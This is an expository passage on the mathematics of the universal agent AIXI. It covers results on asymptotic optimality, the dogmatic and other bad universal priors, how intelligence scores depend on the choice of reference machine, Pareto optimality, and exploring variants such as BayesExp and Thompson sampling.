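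Orseau calls this the good enough effect. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration against reward in a principled way. In one sense the agent does, since it stops because, given its beliefs, another visit to the corridor would lose more reward than it is likely to gain. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one". The behaviour is rational given what the agent believes at the time, even though someone who knew that the corridor had changed could do better.

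### Why every deterministic policy fails the strong condition

Orseau's result concerns Bayes-optimal agents. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether some other kind of agent could do better, and found that no deterministic policy can satisfy the strong condition if the discount function is computable.

Their proof also uses a pair of environments, with the actions up and down. In the first, up always gives 1/2 and down always gives 0. The second is the same until some step T. After that, up still gives 1/2, but down gives 0 until the agent has taken it enough times in a row, and 1 from then on. The run must cover more than a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began.

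With a discount of 0.9, a run is three steps long, because the first two steps carry 19% of the weight and the first three carry 27%. If the agent starts a run in the second environment after step T and continues with down, its rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, with a value of 0.81. If it tries the same run in the first environment and then returns to up, its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 and so on, with a value of 0.36. Staying with up is worth 0.5 in both. If the agent stops after two steps, it gets the same rewards in both environments, so it loses reward without learning what a full run would bring.

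| Discount | Length of a run | Value if the run unlocks the reward of 1 | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 288 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

Suppose a deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. In the first environment, its value at the start of each full run is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimum. The strong condition requires this gap to go to zero, so the policy can complete only finitely many full runs. Let T be a step after the last full run. In the second environment with this T, the policy never unlocks the higher reward, so its value is at most 1/2. Taking down at every step would have a value of at least 3/4, so the gap is at least 1/4 at every step from T on, which contradicts the assumption.

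*A Model-Free Universal AI* states the result for a more lenient condition, strong asymptotic ε-optimality, which requires that the gap eventually stay below any level higher than ε in every true environment of the class. The paper states that no deterministic policy achieves this for any ε below 1/4. This bound matches the gap in Lattimore and Hutter's second environment, but their two environments alone do not quite prove the claim. With a discount of 0.9, each run in the first environment opens a gap of only 0.14, so a policy allowed to fall short by 0.2 could keep completing runs there forever.

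Orseau's corridor covers this case. A deterministic policy that enters the corridor infinitely often in μ has a gap of nearly 1/2 at each late entry. A deterministic policy that stops entering it has a gap of 1/2 in the version of ν that changes after the policy's last visit. Either way, the policy fails for every ε below 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible covers only deterministic policies, because they define a policy as a function that returns one action for each history. However, they state their conclusion as a limit on all agents. Leike and Hutter likewise list strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible" in a table in their 2015 paper on bad universal priors. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) limited the claim to deterministic policies in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. In *A Strongly Asymptotically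 Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) described a randomising agent that meets the strong condition in all computable environments, provided its horizon is bounded. Randomising helps because a policy's value averages over choices it has not made yet, so a small chance of exploring lowers the value only slightly.

### How the discount affects the weak condition

No policy that is both deterministic and computable can meet even the weak condition, which allows endless exploration. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an environment can run a copy of such a policy and give a reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and 1 for any other. The policy then gets 0 at every step when it could get 1. This construction does not work against AIXI because AIXI is not computable, and a similar one failed against Solomonoff's predictor for the same reason.

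Whether an uncomputable policy can bring the average gap to zero depends on the discount function. Each test of an unfamiliar course of action takes about an effective horizon, and the agent has to repeat these tests forever because the environment may change. The average gap can go to zero only if the tests take up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

With geometric discounting, an agent can keep testing while adding little to its average gap. In the up-and-down example with a discount of 0.9, a failed test loses three rewards of 1/2. The gap at each earlier step includes these losses at a discount, and the weights given to any one loss across those steps add up to at most 1. A test therefore adds at most 1.5 to the sum of all the gaps. An agent that begins a test at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 tests in its first million steps, which raise its average gap over those steps by at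 most 0.00003.

With the discount γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), tests cannot become a small part of the agent's life, because half the weight remaining at step t lies in the next t steps. An agent at step 1,000 needs a test of about a thousand steps, and one at step one million needs about a million. Lattimore and Hutter use a second pair of environments for this case. In both, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, but in the second environment, down gives 1 once the agent has taken it at every step from some t to 2t.

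A test that starts at step 1,000 gives 1/4 for a thousand steps and then 1 forever. Its value is about 0.625, compared with 0.5 for staying with up, so an agent that stops making such tests falls at least 1/8 short of the optimal value in some environment. But if the reward never rises to 1, a single test from step 1,000 to step 2,000 brings the average gap over the first 2,000 steps to about 0.06. A test from step one million to step two million has the same effect on the average over the first two million steps. Making the tests rarer does not help, because each one is as long as everything that came before it. No deterministic policy meets even the weak condition with this discount.

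For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter proved that a weakly optimal policy exists for the class of deterministic computable environments. The policy lists these environments and usually takes the action that is best in the first one that fits the history. At step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps. If the agent's current model leads it to neglect a better policy, one of the bursts will eventually happen to follow that policy and show that the model is wrong.

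This agent draws random numbers, but Lattimore and Hutter say that fixing suitable random sequences in advance would make its policy deterministic. The policy is not computable, partly because no algorithm can always find the first environment on the list that fits the history.

The results for the two discounts reflect a more general dependence on how fast the effective horizon grows. Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of t. Lattimore later proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the computable environments unless the ratio of the effective horizon to the time elapsed tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter also note that if one drops the discount and instead considers only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, the negative results still hold but the positive one does not.

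### AIXI's decision and the limits on other agents

AIXI fails the strong condition because it is deterministic, and any deterministic agent would fail it. AIXI also fails the weak condition with a geometric discount, but determinism does not explain that failure, since another deterministic policy succeeds.

| Condition | Discount | AIXI | Other deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | any computable discount | fails | all fail |
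| Weak | geometric | fails | all computable ones fail, but an uncomputable one succeeds |
| Weak | 1/(t(t+1)) | fails | all fail |

The corridor shows why the middle row counts against AIXI in particular. A simple policy for μ and ν, with a discount of 0.9, is to stay at the junction except at steps that are powers of two, when the agent enters the corridor if it is at the junction. If exploring ever gives a reward of 1, the agent explores from then on.

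In μ, this policy spends about 1,200 of its first million steps in the corridor, so its average gap is no more than 0.0006, and the average continues to fall. In ν, it discovers the change soon after it happens. It therefore meets the weak condition in both environments. AIXI has the same information but doesn't follow this policy, because at each step it maximises the discounted reward from that step on. A visit to the corridor at step 2²⁰ would forfeit nearly all of that reward, even though it would barely affect the average in the weak condition, which counts all steps equally.

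A policy that meets the weak condition in every computable environment must therefore sometimes take actions that it expects to earn less reward than others available. Lattimore and Hutter believe that AIXI would become weakly optimal under geometric discounting if it had bursts of exploration like those of their own agent, but they leave the proof open. The modified agent would no longer be Bayes-optimal.

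### Whether the examples are contrived

A corridor that lengthens with the agent's age looks designed to defeat the agent. One could object that real environments are unlikely to resemble ν, so the theorem has little practical meaning. Whether this objection holds depends on which features of ν are necessary for AIXI to fail.

AIXI can stop exploring too soon only if the environment has an action whose results the agent must take it to see. Such actions are common. A commuter who always takes the train doesn't find out how long the drive would have taken, and a firm that never changes its supplier doesn't learn how reliable the others have become. Pure prediction has no such actions, because the agent sees the right answer whatever it guessed.

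The failure also requires a change that the agent can notice only by exploring. Such changes are less common, because people hear about new roads and suppliers from others. If AIXI could observe some sign of the change at the junction, it could learn of the change without entering the corridor. In the proof, the agent's observations contain no information beyond the rewards.

An environment that rewards whatever a policy would not do must contain a copy of that policy, so it is roughly as complex as the policy itself. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the world is generally not adversarial in this way, although an environment that is itself a learning agent might be. Their argument does not cover Orseau's example, where the environment doesn't have to predict AIXI. The change can happen at any step after AIXI's last visit, so the environment's program only needs to add one late date to μ.

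The long corridor is the least natural feature, and many agents would stop exploring without it. Suppose the class of environments and the starting weights stay the same, but a failed exploration leads to only one step with a reward of 0. After a failure at step 10, the agent again gives a probability of 1/12 to any later change. With a discount of 0.9, trying again at any later step is worth at most 1/12 × 1 + 11/12 × 0.45, or about 0.496. Staying is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries again, even though it would lose only half a unit of reward if it did. The growing corridor is necessary only because the proof has to cover every possible prior, including odd ones that make an agent avoid staying at the junction at certain steps.

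AIXI keeps exploring in some changing environments. Suppose it knows that the unexplored action has a 1% chance of improving permanently at each step, and that a failed test again uses up one step. The change becomes more likely to have happened the longer AIXI goes without testing. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best plan is to test about once every 17 steps until a test succeeds. The failure arises in environments that have looked stable for a long time and then change once. Such changes occur in ordinary life, but few people keep testing for them, and testing for all of them would lose more than it gained.

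This makes AIXI's behaviour look sensible if the low probability it assigns to a late change is justified, but nothing in the theory ensures that it is. In the version with one-step tests, an agent that starts with a weight of 0.99 on μ never tries the other action, even if that action would have given a reward of 1 from the first step.

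## Priors that tie AIXI to a fixed policy

Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior, but it requires choosing an environment to suit the agent. In their 2015 paper on bad universal priors, Leike and Hutter chose the prior instead, and proved that for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy and tries nothing else, as long as it expects a little reward from doing so. With such a prior, AIXI can fail at problems as simple as choosing between two levers.

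### The dogmatic prior

Take a computable deterministic policy π, such as "always pull lever A", a universal mixture ξ and a number ε between 0 and 1. The theorem states that there is another universal mixture, ξ′, with the following property. Let h be any history in which every action is the one π would have taken. If

V(π, ξ, h) > ε

then the next action of π is the only optimal action under ξ′. An AIXI that uses ξ′ therefore keeps to π at least until ξ puts the value of continuing with π at ε or less.

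The proof adds one environment, ν, which gives each percept the same probability as ξ does while the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does next. Leike and Hutter call this zero-reward state hell, and they call the prior dogmatic because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy π. ν belongs to AIXI's class because a computer can approximate ξ from below and can check each action against π, which requires π to be computable.

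The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

ξ gives every environment in the class a positive weight, and ξ′ keeps a fraction ε/2 of each, so its weights are also positive. They still add up to at most 1. ξ′ is therefore a universal mixture, and AIXI still rules out no environment in advance.

Suppose AIXI has followed π so far, and the history is h. Then ν(h) = ξ(h), because the two cannot differ before the first deviation. By Bayes' rule, the current weight of ν is

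½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε). Neither weight depends on h. AIXI may receive a million percepts while it follows π, but none of them can be evidence for or against ν, since ν and ξ predict all of them equally well.

It remains to compare the two choices. If AIXI continues with π forever, ν and ξ agree on what it will get, so the value under ξ′ is V(π, ξ, h), which is more than ε. If AIXI deviates, it gets 0 forever in ν and at most 1 under ξ. Deviating is therefore worth at most

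1/(1 + ε) · 0 + ε/(1 + ε) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. With ε = 0.1, deviating is worth at most 0.091, and AIXI keeps to any π whose expected value under ξ exceeds 0.1.

| ε | Weight of ν at every step | Most that deviating can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |

Leike gives another version of the proof in his thesis. Each environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. The agent cannot distinguish an environment from its twin without deviating, so the effect is the same.

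If AIXI deviated once from the fixed policy and received any reward above 0, it would disprove the belief that keeps it on that policy. The weight of ν would fall from 0.909 to 0 at once, and from then on AIXI would act as if its prior were ξ. But AIXI never deviates, because it expects to lose nearly all future reward if it does.

Even a moderate belief in hell can keep AIXI on π. Suppose following π is worth 0.5 and, under ξ, switching away from it is worth 0.9. If ν has weight q, AIXI expects (1 − q) × 0.9 from switching, which is less than 0.5 whenever q is above 0.44. AIXI would therefore stay with π even if it considered hell slightly less likely than not.

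The condition in the theorem concerns the value of π according to ξ, which may at first be far below the true value. This affects how small ε must be to guarantee that AIXI follows π forever. Suppose the true environment μ is deterministic and the value of π in it never falls below c. While AIXI follows π, the weight of μ within ξ never drops below its starting weight w(μ), so V(π, ξ, h) is always at least w(μ) · c. Any ε below that bound ties AIXI to π permanently. For example, if w(μ) = 0.001 and c = 0.5, an ε of 0.0004 is small enough. In a random environment the weight of μ can fall, but a small enough ε makes the probability that AIXI ever leaves π as low as desired.

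### Bandits, loops and bit prediction

Orseau's example requires a corridor that grows with the agent's age and an environment that changes, but the dogmatic prior makes AIXI fail without either. Leike and Hutter note that in a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm whose expected reward is above zero. Suppose arm A always gives 0.5 and arm B always gives 0.9, and let π be "always pull A". With the dogmatic prior for π and a small enough ε, AIXI pulls A forever and gets 0.4 less reward at every step than it would from B.

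Unlike in the earlier case with two arms, a growing effective horizon does not help here. In ν, pulling B also loses all later reward, so the expected loss stays the same however far ahead the agent plans.

In a Markov decision process, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that gives some reward. Suppose a robot can go back and forth between two rooms for a reward of 0.2 per step, while an adjacent third room gives 1 per step. The robot could enter the third room and return at any time without harm, but an AIXI whose prior is dogmatic about going back and forth never enters it.

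The self-optimising theorem still applies to an agent with a growing horizon whose class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes. This class excludes ν because no mistake in an ergodic process is permanent. Leike points out that the growing horizon is essential. If the horizon is bounded, a prior similar to the dogmatic one can trap the agent even within this class. Although an ergodic process cannot contain hell, it can contain a row of 44 states with reward 0. With a discount of 0.9, those 44 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, so the agent avoids them almost as strongly as it would avoid hell.

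In bit prediction, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. The agent guesses the next bit of a computable sequence, then sees the actual bit and gets a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. Let π be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly. Its rewards repeat the pattern 1, 0, 0, and with a discount of 0.9 its value never falls below 0.299. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that tosses a coin gets half right on average.

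AIXI sees every bit of the sequence and learns to predict the next one as well as Solomonoff's observer does. It still gives the opposite answer two times out of three, because it assigns a high probability to an environment in which a correct answer at the wrong moment leads to a reward of 0 forever.

Hutter showed, and Leike and Hutter acknowledge, that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is a single step. With that horizon, the value of following π is almost zero whenever π is about to guess wrongly, so the condition V(π, ξ, h) > ε fails. AIXI loses almost nothing by departing from π, so it gives the right answer and receives a reward of 1, which refutes ν. Hutter's bound of about 2^K(μ) errors in prediction tasks cannot hold in general for AIXI with a longer horizon, because the dogmatic agent keeps making errors forever.

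Leike and Hutter attribute these failures to discounting. An agent that discounts future reward has to start collecting reward early, when it has little data and relies on its prior.

### Why the choice of machine matters more than in prediction

The length of a translating program, or compiler, limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect prediction. If one machine can run another's programs with a compiler of c bits, then anything described on the second machine can be described on the first with at most c extra bits, and the limit on wrong predictions rises by at most about c. Results of this kind are called invariance theorems.

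The dogmatic prior shows that AIXI has no such theorem. With ε = 0.1, changing from ξ to ξ′ divides the weight of each environment by at most 20. This raises the limit on mistakes by less than five for an observer who only predicts, since each mistake halves the probability the observer gives to the data. But the same change can make AIXI pull the worse lever forever instead of the better one.

More generally, Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value at the start is within ε of π's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. AIXI only has to follow π for the steps that carry nearly all the discount weight, which are the first 44 steps for a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.01. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them, so one can set the threshold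 in the dogmatic prior below the smallest of these values. If the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, π does not have to be computable, because a finite table can hold all its actions.

The indifference prior causes a different failure, for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. The prior's machine reads m extra random bits at the start of each program and uses one per step. If the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other before passing it to the environment. The agent has no information about the coming bits, so both actions lead to the same distribution of percepts at every step. Every policy is therefore optimal under the mixture, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine has to be built for a particular m, and the result fails if the agent lives longer.

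The Gödel prior in Leike's thesis targets AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that runs a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates its own value. Leike describes a machine on which such a proof would imply that the proof system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never approves any program.

### Intelligence scores on a different machine

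A policy's Legg–Hutter score is its initial value under the mixture ξ. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same mixture as the score. Leike and Hutter found that if the mixtures differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

The agent that minimises expected reward under ξ has the lowest score. Scoring this low is as difficult as scoring high, since minimising a reward r is the same as maximising 1 − r. No computable policy does this exactly. But a computable policy can store the minimising agent's actions for the first 44 steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With a discount of 0.9, its score is within 0.01 of the minimum. One can build a dogmatic prior for this policy that makes AIXI take the same actions for those 44 steps. The score of this AIXI under ξ is then also within 0.01 of the minimum, even though it has the highest possible score under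 its own mixture.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. AIXI takes some first action a. The new measure assigns weight 0.99 to an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is a and reward 1 forever otherwise. It divides the remaining 0.01 among all environments in the same proportions as before. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

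A third result is that any computable policy π, even one that does nothing, has almost the highest possible score under the dogmatic prior for π. This is because AIXI behaves almost exactly like π under that prior.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is balanced Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on a weighted average over the environments. Leike shows that this is the same as having the highest Legg–Hutter score, so it depends on the universal Turing machine in the same way.

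*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg, Hutter and Orseau, still uses AIXI as the upper bound of the measure. This is correct as long as the agent and the measure share a prior. The paper concedes that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, it suggests gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

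The same paper's account of exploration is less careful. It states that AIXI automatically solves the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. A dogmatic AIXI is sufficiently certain from the first step, before it has any evidence. It therefore never explores, even though it makes the trade-off correctly according to its own prior.

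*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues more broadly that the performance of any software depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about the intelligence of the software alone is subjective. The dependence is unusually strong for AIXI because the machine determines the agent's prior beliefs about the world. It is less clear that the conclusion applies to a program whose behaviour can be tested on a given computer.

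### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but it does not distinguish AIXI from other policies either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. This definition compares policies in each environment separately and uses no weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, and Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too.

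The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy, σ, does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must therefore differ, so there is a history h′ that both could produce, after which π takes action α and σ takes a different action β.

A "buddy environment" for π first gives exactly the percepts in h′. If the agent's next action is α, it gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0. Both policies act identically during h′ and get the same rewards. After that, π gets 1 at every step and σ gets 0. If they first differ at step 10 and the discount is 0.9, the value of π is higher by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. So σ does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

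The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. It is also very simple, with finitely many hidden states, so restricting the class to environments of that kind would not make Pareto optimality more informative. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose at random, using an environment that rewards an action π is more likely to take than σ is.

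AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always takes the worst action it can find. Later papers do not always mention this. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) introduces AIXI as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising" in Hutter's sense, although every policy is Pareto optimal and no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also lists both properties, but adds that a bad prior, notably the dogmatic prior, can prevent AIXI from converging to optimal action.

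In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", a claim Leike considers seriously challenged. AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior, so Leike regards it as a relative theory of intelligence. On-policy convergence holds for any prior, but it is a guarantee about what AIXI learns, not about how much reward it gets.

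### Whether one can exclude the bad machines

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. A programmer who defined AIXI in an ordinary programming language would not include an instruction that punishes every departure from lever A. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and suggest that their results could guide the search for a natural one. But it is hard to define "natural" without already having a machine in mind.

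One proposal is to require short compilers. Let U be an ordinary reference machine and U′ a bad one. If each machine can run the other's programs with only a few extra bits, then perhaps neither can contain much bias. The table gives upper bounds on these compiler sizes, taken from Leike and Hutter's paper and Leike's thesis. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself.

| Prior | Extra bits to run U′ on U | Extra bits to run U on U′ |
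|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + constant | 0 |

The requirement works better against the indifference prior than against the dogmatic prior. For an agent that lives a million steps, the indifference prior's machine needs a million extra bits to run an ordinary program, so any reasonable limit excludes it. The dogmatic prior's machine needs only four extra bits when ε = 0.1 and ten when ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the number of extra bits an ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs depends on how complex π is. A limit on this number can exclude dogmatic priors for complicated policies, but "always pull lever A" takes very few bits to describe. The Gödel machine needs no extra bits to run ordinary programs.

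Even where the requirement works, it shifts the problem to the choice of U, because "short" means short relative to U. If U is itself a dogmatic machine, it passes the test perfectly, and the machines closest to it also pass.

Requiring the prior to treat good and bad outcomes symmetrically does not exclude dogmas either. Leike and Hutter mention that one can choose a symmetric universal prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. Such a prior would have to balance every environment with one in which the rewards are reversed. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 0.49 to an environment where lever A pays 0.6 and any other action leads to 0 forever. It then gives 0.49 to the reversed environment, where lever A pays 0.4 and any other action leads to 1 forever. AIXI pulls A first to find out which environment it is in. If it sees 0.6, the reversed environment is refuted,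 and the original one now has a weight of at least 0.96. AIXI stays with lever A from then on, even if lever B would have paid 0.9.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find natural machines without first choosing a reference machine. He starts with a random string s of a million bits, which an ordinary machine running a random program prints with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a bad machine that prints s if its program is the single bit 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. The bad machine is also universal, but it prints s with a probability of more than 1/2.

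The bad machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, because it has to be given s. Müller therefore considered a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and then behaves like some machine, possibly a new one, from which the walk continues. The walk avoids machines that are not universal. If unnatural machines are hard to imitate, the walk should rarely visit them. The long-run share of time it spends at each machine would then be an objective measure of how natural that machine is.

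The long-run shares do not exist. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which Mᵢ reads i random bits. If they are all 0, Mᵢ turns into a fixed ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chances of moving on to the next machine are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.29. A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least that chance of following the series forever and never coming back. As a result, the probability of finding the walk at any given machine goes to zero.

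Müller also argues more generally that every such attempt must fail. If all the outputs of any set of machines are relabelled by a fixed computable rule, such as exchanging certain strings, the new machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did. No criterion based on imitation can therefore distinguish between the two sets, yet strings that were simple on the original machines may be complex on the new ones. He compares this to renaming the objects that the strings describe, and concludes that some of the ambiguity will remain in any approach.

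The walk settles down when restricted to certain smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set returns to one particular universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and different choices give different results, so this is the same regress as with compilers. Müller also proves that one machine's share in such a set is at most 2^c times another's, where c is the number of bits the first needs to imitate the second. For a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1, a limit of this kind would allow up to 16 times the ordinary machine's share, so it would not guarantee that the dogma gets a low weight.

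Finding a natural machine would not satisfy some critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. On this view, the weighting itself is the problem, so a better definition of simplicity would not solve it.

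The failure to define natural machines doesn't show that ordinary ones are bad. Leike and Hutter prove that no guarantee of AIXI's success at bandits or sequence prediction can hold for every universal machine, but they do not prove that AIXI fails at these tasks on a machine based on, say, a common programming language. On such a machine, an environment that punishes departures from lever A is about as simple as one that rewards them, and it has many competitors. A strong dogma there would be surprising, though nobody has proved that there is none. Orseau's example works with any prior, so choosing a better machine would not avoid it.

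### Whether a bad prior is a fault of the agent

One can also defend AIXI by accepting that its prior is never neutral. A concept that is simple in one language may be complex in another, so choosing a machine gives the agent some initial knowledge. If this knowledge includes a strong belief that an action is disastrous, a sensible agent avoids the action, just as a person convinced that a mushroom is deadly does not eat it to check. On this view, AIXI's refusal to explore is the correct response to a bad belief, and whoever supplied the belief is to blame.

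This is a fair defence of AIXI as a model of rational choice, because no rule for acting on beliefs could do well with every possible belief. Hutter made the same defence for agents that have to guess about a trap. But accepting it means giving up the original claim that an agent with almost no assumptions about the world would come to act well in it. If the designer has to supply a good prior, AIXI's success depends on what the designer knows.

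The second part of the defence is that AIXI still predicts accurately on the path it takes, so a teacher could correct its mistaken beliefs by choosing its actions for a while. In the two-lever case, if the teacher makes the agent pull lever B once and the agent receives 0.9, that reward refutes ν and removes the dogma.

Leike's reading of the self-optimising theorem supports this. He stresses that the history in the theorem can come from any policy, including one that explores far more than AIXI would. If the theorem's condition holds along that history and AIXI then takes over, the value of its policy approaches the best attainable value as the history gets longer. A Bayesian agent that would not explore enough on its own can therefore learn enough from another policy's exploration.

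It is harder to say how long the teacher has to continue. Under some dogmatic priors, any action is allowed for the first 1,000 steps and only later deviations lead to hell, so a teacher who stops at step 1,000 will not have refuted the prediction of hell. Leike notes that, in general, one would have to wait until AIXI's value is close enough to the optimum in the true environment, which an agent cannot check without knowing that environment.

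## Agents that explore enough to converge, and what it costs them

Several researchers have changed how AIXI turns its beliefs into actions, so that the agent explores enough without a teacher. They proved that these altered agents approach the best attainable value in every computable environment, though each in a slightly different sense. To do this, an agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be bad, and in a dangerous environment some of them turn out to be bad.

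### Why occasional random actions are not enough

The simplest change is to make AIXI act at random now and then, for example with probability 1/t at step t. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this kind of exploration is enough in Markov decision processes but can fail in general environments, where chances to learn may become ever rarer.

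Suppose an unfamiliar action shows its effect only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that tries it with probability 1/t at step t makes on average 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 useful trial in its infinite life, and has a 29% chance of making none. Even if the probability falls more slowly, the agent can still miss effects that appear more rarely.

A similar problem arises when the agent must explore for several steps in a row. In the up-and-down example with a discount of 0.9, the agent has to choose "down" three times in a row to unlock the higher reward. If it explores one step at a time with probability 1/t, the chance of a full run at step 1,000 is about one in a billion, and the agent completes only finitely many runs even if it acts forever.

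### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 doctoral thesis, explores when it expects to learn a lot. It measures learning by information gain, which is the change in the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. If the agent observes h′ after the history h, the gain in bits is

Σ w(ν | hh′) · log₂( w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) )

with the sum over all environments ν. The gain is zero if the weights stay the same. Before acting, the agent can work out a policy's expected gain by averaging over the percepts that ξ predicts. An action has an expected gain of zero if all the environments that still have weight agree on its result.

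At each step t, BayesExp does the following:

1. It finds the policy with the highest expected information gain over the next effective horizon.
2. If this gain is above a threshold εₜ, it follows that policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise it takes the action AIXI would take.

The threshold falls towards zero over time. In the two-armed case, an AIXI with a discount of 0.9 that assigns probability 0.05 to arm B being good never pulls B. For BayesExp, the expected information gain is zero from pulling A and 0.29 bits from pulling B, so it pulls B once the threshold falls below 0.29 bits.

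The same rule overcomes a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives hell a weight of 0.909, so an action that shows whether hell is real has an expected information gain of about 0.44 bits. AIXI avoids this action because it expects a loss, while BayesExp takes it because it is not certain that hell is real. If hell is real, BayesExp learns this but suffers the loss that AIXI expected.

In the small class of environments based on Orseau's corridor, AIXI stopped exploring after a single failed visit at step 10. At step 1,000, BayesExp would assign a probability of 0.082 to the reward for exploring having appeared since step 10, so it would expect to gain 0.41 bits from another visit. If that visit also failed, any later visit could be expected to gain at most 0.011 bits, and BayesExp would not explore again until its threshold fell below that.

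Exploration becomes rare because the amount the agent can expect to learn is limited. The total information it expects to gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, a measure of its initial uncertainty. Suppose the entropy is 100 bits and the threshold is still 0.01. The agent can then expect at most 10,000 bursts of exploration. With a discount of 0.9, each burst lasts 44 steps, so the agent expects to spend at most 440,000 steps exploring. This is 44% of the first million steps but only 0.44% of the first hundred million. In a particular environment μ, the limit can be higher by a factor of 1/w(μ), which may be enormous.

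Leike credits Lattimore with proving that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. The result covers environments with randomness, whereas the exploring agent that Lattimore and Hutter described in 2011 needed deterministic ones. The result requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time. BayesExp is deterministic, so it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal.

### Thompson sampling

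William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore in 1933, for choosing between uncertain options such as the arms of a bandit. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments. Their agent draws one environment ρ at random, using its current weights as the probabilities. It follows the best policy for ρ for one effective horizon, then draws again.

With two arms and a belief of 0.05 that B is good, the agent draws an environment in which B is good about one time in 20, and then pulls B. If B is good, the agent stays with it from then on. Under a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, about one draw in 11 gives an environment other than the one with hell. The agent departs from the dogmatic policy the first time it draws an environment with a different best policy, and any reward above 0 then rules out the environment with hell.

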